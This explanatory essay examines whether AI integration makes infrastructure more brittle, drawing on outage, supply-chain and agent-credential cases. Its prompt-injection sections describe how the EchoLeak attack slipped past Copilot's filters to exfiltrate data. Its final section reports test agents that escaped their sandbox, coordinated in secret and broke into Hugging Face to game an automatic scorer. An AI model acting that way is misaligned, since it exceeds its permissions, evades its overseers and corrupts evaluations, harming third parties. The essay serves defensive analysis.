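# Is AI integration making civilisation more or less brittle over time?

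## What would make a civilisation brittle, and how would we know if that was changing?

A system is brittle if it tends to suffer large, lasting losses from small or narrow shocks. The term comes from materials science, where glass is called brittle because it shatters without bending, while mild steel bends and keeps bearing the load. For a civilisation, brittleness means that such shocks can cause severe and lasting disruption to the services that keep people fed, paid, warm and treated when they are ill, most of which now run on networked computers. The opposite is resilience, which Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat as the capacity of infrastructure to absorb shocks, recover from them and adapt.

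Artificial intelligence can both increase and reduce brittleness. Companies and public bodies are using AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a shell or a company's own software. An agent that checks invoices has to log in to the accounting system, so its owner gives it a credential, which is a password, key or token that grants access. An attacker who steals the credential or tricks the agent can act in that system too. But the same AI models can also find vulnerabilities in program code, which are flaws that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner did not permit. They can also write patches, which are software changes that remove those flaws.

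Brittleness is separate from how often things break. Trains that fail every week don't make a city brittle if they are running again within the hour. But a city with only one water plant is very brittle if the plant would take a year to replace, even if it has run perfectly for thirty years.

Three tests make brittleness easier to assess. Entry is the number of points where an attacker could get into a system or influence it (the attack surface) or where an accident could start. Spread is how far a failure travels from there. Recovery is the time needed to restore service. Multiplying the three gives a crude figure for loss. Ten incidents a year that each stop five services for two hours add up to a loss of 100 service-hours. A single incident that stops 1,000 services for ten days causes a loss of 240,000 service-hours, though it counts as only one failure.

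A single change can improve one test and worsen another. Software companies used to release updates occasionally, and customers installed them when they chose. *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (Jaikaran, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how companies moved to continuous updating through channels built into their products. This made updates easier to deliver and helps close security holes quickly, but it also means a faulty update can reach every customer and do harm faster.

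### Complexity and tight coupling

The best-known account of how small faults become large accidents is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sorts technological systems along two dimensions. The first runs from linear to complex interactions. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, steps follow an expected order, and a fault shows up where it occurs. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time.

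The other dimension is coupling. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a US health-research agency's summary of the book of that name, explains tight coupling as dependence on time, meaning that a process must finish within a certain period once it has begun. Many health-care organisations are complex, but by this measure only hospitals are tightly coupled. A clinic can move Tuesday's appointments to Thursday, but a surgical team cannot stop halfway through an operation and come back later.

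Complexity makes the first faults hard to understand, and tight coupling leaves too little time to work them out. Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems with both, which is why he calls them "normal". His central case is the near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He also argues that extra safeguards can backfire because each one adds complexity. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

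A rival school of researchers, who study "high-reliability organisations", replies that training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting errors have kept some complex and tightly coupled systems safe for decades. In a draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) accepted that software failures had not yet had catastrophic consequences for society. In the published version, Perrow (2011) argued that the greater danger lay in management, because large, dominant companies prefer integrated software to modular software, and a small faulty part can compromise the whole of an integrated design.

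Sharma and Pursiainen apply the theory to AI in infrastructure. They expect small disturbances inside AI systems to spread through networks of dependent systems and escalate in electricity and telecommunications. They also expect AI to cope badly with events unlike its training data, and crises tend to consist of such events. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it identifies where to look but not how large the effect is.

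### Monoculture

Perrow's accidents spread through connections. Many systems can also fail at once because they share a component or a flaw, which engineers call a common-mode failure. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the classic case that uniform software makes such failures more likely. It criticised Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, by one count the paper cites.

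They argue that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society only if the target is unique and indispensable, such as the system that handles emergency calls, or if the attack cascades from machine to machine. A society can identify its unique targets and concentrate its defenders there. Cascades are harder to stop, and they depend on machines having the same weaknesses. The worms Nimda and Slammer, self-copying programs of the early 2000s, spread quickly because nearly all Windows machines had the same vulnerabilities.

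Geer and colleagues then distinguish redundancy, which means having spares, from diversity, which means using different kinds of software. People easily confuse the two. If a server has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a given day, and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if both run the same flawed software, an attack that stops one also stops the other, and the chance of losing both is again about one in a hundred. Only diversity protects against such an attack. They propose that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in any critical industry.

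The trade association that published the paper had fought Microsoft in the antitrust case, and the paper's proposed remedies seem to reflect that dispute, but its reasoning does not depend on it. The reasoning does omit a drawback of diversity. An organisation running three operating systems has three sets of flaws to track and patch, so diversity limits how far an attack can spread but gives attackers more ways in.

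### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

An accident caused by a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike illustrates all three tests. The company's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of intrusion. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor all activity and where a fault crashes the whole machine.

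CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. A feature added in February 2024 defined 21, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early update accepted any value in field 21. On 19 July, a new content file required a particular value there. The validation program approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. None of these mistakes would have done harm alone, which fits Perrow's pattern. Customers could run an older version of the sensor for safety, but new content files still went out to everyone.

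According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it spread to about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. But their 50% rule would not have flagged the danger, because the shared part that failed was a security product installed on a tiny share of machines.

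Those machines belonged to organisations that many others depend on. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) notes that CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 companies, and lists airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services among those hit. Five US airlines grounded flights, and some bank customers could not reach their accounts. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it had data for. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly involved patient care, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring unborn babies.

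*Recovery.* Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Some came back after repeated restarts, but technicians had to repair many by hand, one at a time. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* reports that more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Services often returned sooner. Among the hospital services that Tully and colleagues timed, 58% were back within six hours and 8% took more than 48. Recovery varied widely between organisations. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights and put its loss at $500 million.

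The outage revealed brittleness in how far a failure can spread, since one small file disrupted several sectors on several continents. Recovery went better, but conditions were favourable. The supplier knew what it had done, said so, and withdrew the file, and nobody was working against the repair. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the incident, reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto its downtime procedures, they last upwards of 24 days on average. The two figures measure different things, but that alone can't explain a gap between hours and weeks.

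CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and pausing before each larger group. This limits how far a faulty update can spread, but the machines in the last group wait longest for protection against a new method of attack.

### From flaw to installed patch

The mistake in the Falcon sensor crashed computers but didn't give anyone unauthorised access to them. A vulnerability spreads in much the same way, except that someone may be looking for it.

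A vulnerability begins when a programmer writes a flaw into a product, nearly always by accident. The flaw may then go unnoticed for years. (The Falcon flaw lasted almost five months.) A criminal or spy who discovers it will keep quiet and build an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. A well-meaning researcher usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and delaying publication so that they can fix it. The maintainers confirm the report, then write, test and release a patch. The flaw commonly receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Finally, users must install the patch on every machine that runs the software.

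A software patch protects only the machines on which it has been installed. In 2003 the Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. In 2017 the WannaCry worm exploited one that had been patched two months earlier, and *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* records that five English hospitals had to divert emergency patients.

Users have reasons to delay patching, some of them good. Geer and colleagues identify two groups that drop out of patching. One is the many people who do not understand the process or care to. The other is the few critical infrastructure operators who need reliability so much that they cannot patch casually, since a patch can introduce a fault of its own. Many of these operators run operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and switches, and may have to shut down the equipment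 before they can change the software.

Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines changed. The catalogue entry may describe the flaw as well. A competent attacker can use this information to write an exploit and attack everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Maintainers cannot prevent this by keeping the patch secret, because users need it to fix the flaw.

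A machine is in danger from the day an attacker has a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. AI could speed up finding flaws, fixing them and writing exploits for them. If owners still install patches as slowly as before, faster discovery and repair will leave a growing number of publicly known flaws with patches that they haven't installed.

### Two claims, and what would decide between them

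The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asserts that AI both strengthens defence and enables more sophisticated attacks. Hardly anyone disputes that, but people disagree about which effect is larger and how long each will last.

People who expect AI to make civilisation more brittle point first to AI agents. The World Economic Forum observes that agents multiply the identities, credentials and permissions that an organisation has to manage. If most agents run on models from a few suppliers, they add a new layer of systems exposed to common-mode failure. Staff who no longer do a job by hand lose the ability to take over when the agents fail, so recovery takes longer. The most serious version is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together and people cannot regain control.

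Others expect AI to make infrastructure more secure. Software is insecure largely because there is more code than skilled people can examine, and AI greatly expands the capacity to examine it. A given version of a program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities. Defenders can search their own code before release and need to fix each flaw only once, whereas an attacker needs a flaw that nobody has yet removed. On this view, the present surge of discoveries is clearing a backlog, and infrastructure could become much harder to break than it has ever been, perhaps before highly capable AI is widely available.

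These claims predict different things under each test.

| Test | Signs of growing brittleness | Signs of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Break-ins through agents rise faster than the number of agents in use; exploits arrive sooner and installation is no quicker | Owners install patches before exploits appear; equally thorough searches of the same code find fewer serious flaws each year |
| Spread | A single fault or break-in stops more organisations and sectors than similar ones used to | Failures stay within one organisation or one kind of software |
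| Recovery | Outages last longer, and staff cannot run the service without the AI | Outages get shorter, and manual fallbacks work when operators try them |

The figures that are easiest to obtain are the least useful for measuring brittleness. A rise in entries in the CVE list of known software vulnerabilities can mean that programmers are introducing more flaws or that people are finding more of the old ones, which have opposite implications. Incident counts measure how often incidents happen, and they also rise as victims get better at noticing and reporting them.

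The rare, very large failures matter most, and a record of a few years contains almost no information about them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% a year. There is then about a 90% chance of going a decade without one. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, that chance is still about 82%, so ten calm years would barely help us tell which risk we faced. Perrow correctly said in 2008 that software had caused no catastrophe, but that was weak evidence about the future.

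No single index of brittleness exists, in part because nobody collects the data. Tully and colleagues knew of no public or private body that could monitor US health-care technology in near-real time. They could study the CrowdStrike outage because they were already probing hospital networks from outside for a project on ransomware. They covered only hospitals that used one company's patient-record software, and they could not see whether staff had found a workaround.

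Even with better monitoring, people would still have to decide how much weight to give different kinds of harm. If a change halved the number of break-ins but doubled the length of the worst outage, a bank worried about routine theft would welcome it, but a hospital that can last three days on its generators would not.

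## What new ways in does an AI agent open when it holds credentials and tools?

An AI agent gives attackers a new way in because its behaviour depends on the text it reads, and outsiders can write some of that text. An ordinary accounting program runs fixed code, so an attacker has to find a flaw in it or steal a password. An agent doing the same job decides what to do next from the invoices, emails and web pages it reads, so a sentence planted in an invoice may be enough to misdirect it. Whoever stores the agent's credentials also becomes a target for ordinary theft.

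### How an agent acts on someone's behalf

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around the model does everything else. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay the week's approved invoices. The software sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the inbox for invoices. The software runs the search using an access token that the manager granted when she set the agent up. It then adds the results to the prompt and sends it back to the model, which outputs the next tool to use. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is done.

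At each step the mail service or the bank checks that the token is valid, but it cannot check what prompted the request. If a line in one of the invoices led the model to request a payment to a stranger's account, the bank would receive that request with the manager's valid token.

When an AI agent holds credentials and tools, someone without authority can trick it into using its authority for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that approves purchases. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts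 and approves payments through the agent. Nobody notices for some time, because the audit logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is planting text that causes an AI to follow the planter's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name or an address, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the website's own command and whatever the user typed to the database separately, so that the database never treats the user's text as a command.

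Language models have no such separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the user's request and the stranger's email end up in one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train a model to favour the user's instructions, but a model's response to a label is a learned tendency, so it sometimes fails. Checking the input doesn't solve the problem either. A program can check that a date field contains a date, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary prose is too flexible for that kind of check.

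Many vendors sell filters that look for malicious instructions. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. That rate would be excellent against accidents, but attackers can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who sends 50 differently worded emails through a 95% filter has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of getting at least one past it. With a 99% filter, the chance is still about 40%.

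### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and company files but cannot send anything out cannot deliver the files to an attacker. If it can read the files and send messages but never sees outside text, an attacker cannot instruct it. An agent that browses the web and sends messages but holds no private data gives an attacker nothing to steal.

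It is hard to separate private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email account alone provides the first two, and usually the third as well. Even loading an image can send out stolen text, hidden in the image's web address. Willison is particularly worried by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to AI models, because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Each maker can check its own tool, but only the user knows which other tools are running beside it.

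The trifecta describes theft, and an agent can do serious damage without an outward channel. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A member of staff outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and erases the record of who has been getting into the network. For a water company or a hospital, an agent that can delete files or change settings may be more dangerous than one that can leak documents. (Agents have also entered outside systems without anyone planting instructions, which is a different problem.)

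### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security showed how the trifecta could work against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack, called EchoLeak. An outsider sends an ordinary-looking email with instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it or click on anything. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, it retrieves the email along with the internal documents it needs for the answer. The planted instructions make it put private information into a web address in its reply, and the employee's software contacts that address automatically.

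Microsoft had several defences against this, including a filter for planted instructions, a rule that removed outside links and a list of approved web destinations. The researchers found a way past each one. Layering imperfect defences multiplies protection only if they fail independently, but an attacker who studies them can design a single message to pass them all.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Because Microsoft runs the service centrally, the fix protected every customer at once, without anyone having to install a patch, which is one of the slowest steps in ordinary software repair. Running it centrally also meant that one flaw exposed every customer, and more than 10,000 businesses had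 adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's instructions extracting data from a working commercial AI system. Willison's list of similar demonstrations goes back to April 2023 and includes products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack, so whether EchoLeak was first depends on what counts as a case. He also observes that the makers usually fixed each flaw by blocking the channel through which the data left. The models themselves remained open to planted instructions.

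### How far one compromise reaches

When one agent holds the credentials for many services, a single compromise can expose them all. Suppose a firm uses ten online services, each with its own account and password, and each password has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The firm would lose control of 0.1 services a year on average, with roughly a 10% chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing all ten. If it instead gives one agent a token for each service, and the agent also has a 1% chance of being compromised, the average is still 0.1 services a year, but the firm now has a 1% chance of losing all ten together.

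The second arrangement is much more brittle for a firm that could manage for a week without any one service but not without all ten at once, even though the average is the same. Staff usually keep their own accounts after the firm adds an agent, so the firm has both risks and the average doubles.

Prompt injection can also let an attacker reach one service through another. If outsiders can plant text in any of the ten services, and one agent connects to them all, text planted in each service has a possible route to all ten, which makes 100 routes. Dividing the work among agents that each connect to fewer services cuts that number quickly.

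| Arrangement | Services exposed by one compromise | Routes from planted text to an action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with ten tokens | 10 | 100 |
| Two agents with five tokens each | 5 | 50 |
| Five agents with two tokens each | 2 | 20 |
| Ten agents with one token each | 1 | 10 |

These figures assume that the agents don't pass text to one another, and that every token allows every action. They also make the old arrangement look safer than it often is. An employee who is logged in to ten services on one laptop can lose all ten to a single piece of malicious software, and an attacker who steals an email account can often use it to reset the other passwords. Agents add more places where access is concentrated to those that already existed, and attackers can manipulate some of the new ones with text.

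### Salesloft Drift

The largest thefts involving AI products have so far used stolen credentials. In August 2025 attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, where they keep client records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

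Drift could enter those accounts because its customers had connected it through OAuth, a common method that lets one service act in another without the password. When a customer approves the connection, the other service issues a token, and Salesloft held tokens for all its connected customers. A law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that Salesloft confirmed the attackers had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens. With those tokens, the attackers did not need to break into each customer separately.

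Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves exported large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August and then searched it for further credentials. Customers' support records, for example, can contain passwords and cloud-computing keys that someone pasted into a message. Google judged that the main purpose was to collect credentials, so the thieves probably stole the Salesforce data to reach other systems.

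Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which stopped further access to Salesforce. Eight days later Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Cancelling the tokens did not secure the passwords in the copied records, which hundreds of customers each had to find and replace.

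AI mattered here only because a chat agent that can look up customer records and email needs access to them, which gave companies a new reason to grant it. Anyone who already has the agent's access tokens can use them without manipulating the model, and any other product with the same connections would have served the attackers equally well.

### LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise of 2026 started further from the eventual victims. LiteLLM is a free program that connects other software to AI models from several suppliers. Programmers download it from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, and often run it on machines that also hold keys to AI services and cloud computers.

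The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built their own software. LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that let the infection spread. The developers had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, they ran every step of the build in one shared environment, and they stored long-lasting credentials for publishing LiteLLM there. The attackers used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March.

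Those versions collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed them. One version ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Some victims never chose to install LiteLLM, because other programs, including software for building agents, could install it automatically.

Dholakia and Jaff report that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The longer figure seems more likely. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, which would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes even if every one took a malicious version.

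The number of victims is less certain. In August the security company CloudSEK published a dataset, based on about 434,000 files captured by the attackers, that suggested possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations. StepSecurity, another vendor, counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations in the same material. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it had counted files and theft events, although some coverage, including an analysis by the vendor Corgea (2026), described the 434,000 as separate build systems. Corgea also warns that the totals cover TeamPCP's whole March campaign, and that many of the organisations probably lost data through Trivy and never installed the bad LiteLLM versions. An organisation's presence in the dataset also doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials.

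A few consequences are better supported. The security company Checkmarx said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its code repositories and publish malicious software. The recruitment company Mercor said the LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

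*Recovery.* The stolen keys remained usable after the malicious versions were removed, much as crashed machines stayed down after CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file. Owners had to find and replace every key that an infected machine could reach. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reported that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months later. The FBI warned in July that people connected with the attackers would probably keep using stolen credentials long after the original theft.

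The LiteLLM compromise did not need AI either, since attackers have poisoned ordinary software packages in the same way for years. But AI may have been involved in the earlier break-in at Trivy. The blogger Stéphane Robert reports that an account called hackerbot-claw stole a Trivy access token in February 2026, during a campaign against seven software projects. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on an Anthropic model. That description could be false, and even if it is true, a person could have carried out the same attack by hand.

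Of the three cases, only EchoLeak depended on an AI model following planted instructions, and it has no known victims. The other two had victims, and both relied on stolen credentials. So far, companies have lost more by storing powerful tokens insecurely than by letting models read hostile text, though this could change as agents gain more access.

### Is the exposure growing?

The consultancy McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These figures measure how many firms have gone beyond trials, so a firm with one agent that summarises public reports counts the same as a firm with hundreds that can spend money.

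Counts of the credentials that agents hold would be more useful but are much harder to get. The nearest substitute is the number of credentials that programmers publish by mistake. Most of these figures come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials and so benefits if the problem looks large. AppSec Santa, a site that relays its data, reports 28.65 million new leaked secrets on the public part of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. Programmers made 43% more changes to public code over the same period, so leaks per change fell slightly, and the growth in code accounts for the rise in leaks.

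Agents seem to have accounted for a small part of the secrets leaked in 2025. Wyldcode, relaying the same vendor's findings, reports 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP tools, 2,117 of them confirmed as valid. All 24,008 would be less than 0.1% of the year's leaks. The number may rise as more people set up these tools, partly because some setup instructions tell users to put the key directly in the file.

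Owners are slow to cancel leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. At that rate, about half would still work in 2028. The sample probably overstates the delay for companies in general, since it comes from a vendor and covers credentials that owners left in public view, but it does show that the LiteLLM victims were not unusual.

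Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often agents run with all of their user's permissions. Programming agents commonly do, because they run on the programmer's own computer unless someone sets up a restricted environment. Developers are also requiring user approval less often. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for its programming agent, Claude Code, on several plans. In this mode, the agent proceeds without asking the user to approve each action. People who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them, so the change may reduce safety less than it appears to. But safety then depends more on the agent's built-in checks and on whatever limits the owner has placed on its access.

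Without these counts, nobody can tell whether break-ins through agents are rising faster than the number of agents. But there are almost certainly more and more places where access is concentrated, which is enough to increase the largest possible loss from one compromise.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The most dependable defence is to assume that someone will eventually mislead the agent and to limit what it can do when that happens. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access it needs for its task. For example, an agent that reports on unpaid invoices should be able to read the accounts but not make payments. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking permission at each request rather than once at the start, giving every agent its own identity, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. It also recommends requiring a person's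 approval for high-stakes actions.

Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with a planted instruction, but it doesn't stop the agent from following it. Someone also has to decide what access each agent needs and update that access when the job changes. Owners give agents broad access so that no one has to keep granting more.

A stolen token that expires after fifteen minutes is useless to someone who tries it five months later. PyPI recommends that developers replace long-lasting publishing tokens with a system that issues a new token for each release, and LiteLLM has adopted it. This would have blocked the theft that let attackers publish the bad versions, though an attacker who is active inside the build system at the right moment can still use a token before it expires. Short lifetimes also help less if a thief steals the credential that renews the token, as the Drift attackers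 did when they stole "refresh tokens".

*Delayed updates.* LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, escaped the attack because its developers had specified an exact version of every component. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. PyPI suggests that users wait about three days before installing a new release. The compromised version lasted less than three hours, so that wait would have been ample protection. But waiting also delays security patches, so PyPI advises making an exception for them. Waiting also works only if someone checks the new version in the meantime, since otherwise the attack is just delayed.

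### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text

A more ambitious approach is to build agents so that outside text cannot choose their actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against rules before any action. If the program is about to send a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email, the software can stop and ask the user.

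Debenedetti and colleagues tested the system, called CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no such defence. That drop seems acceptable for a firm that handles payments, but someone also has to write the rules, and the design suits tasks that the user can specify in advance. It works badly for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the agent is then supposed to take its instructions from the outside text.

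The evidence is weaker for defences that rely on the model to spot attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the attacks were adapted to each defence instead of drawn from a fixed list, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low attack success rate on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. It is more informative to ask what the agent could still do after an attack succeeded.

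Product makers can also trade some usefulness for safety. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. An assistant with this restriction is safer, but it may miss a customer's email that contains the answer a user needs.

### What governments advise

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is needed, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. In a passage highlighted in the software vendor TinyFish's newsletter, they ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead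 of efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 notice adds advice on monitoring agents live, recording what they do and halting them.

This advice is cautious, and many organisations have already gone beyond it. According to the guidance's opening, agents increasingly support essential work in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance is advisory, so an operator that ignores it faces no penalty under it. It also contains no test results, so operators get a long list of recommended measures but little help deciding which to pay for first.

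Some of the measures could also share a weakness. The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against the organisation's policy. If both agents run on the same model, a planted instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other, just as a software flaw can disable both a server and its backup. A check in ordinary code, such as a fixed payment limit, avoids this problem because the wording of an email can't change the limit.

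## What did the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 reveal?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers although nobody had told them to attack those organisations, either directly or through planted instructions. They often needed only common weaknesses, such as leaked credentials and weak passwords, to get in, and some victims never noticed. The known damage was small, and the companies that investigated stopped the agents.

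The best-documented cases began as tests of how well AI models can hack. Developers run these tests, called cybersecurity evaluations, to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The tester asks an agent to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agent normally works in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released models, to measure the most a model can do.

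### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. Agents running on a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards also took part.

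The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal OpenAI service. They used that service to leave messages for one another, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get passing marks on tasks they could not solve. In a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had inferred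 a slightly different motive, judging that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

METR could read the agents' written reasoning, so its explanation is probably better. But its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. On either explanation, the agents attacked Hugging Face because of what it might be storing, so an organisation can become a target without having any enemies.

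The agents got into Hugging Face by combining credentials its users had exposed online with flaws in how the site processed uploaded datasets. Less than 13 hours after first running a command on one machine, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets.

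OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the internal download service had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI judges in hindsight that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

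Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort its security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff traced the break-in to the company's own agents after an alert on 19 July, and told Hugging Face on 20 July.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

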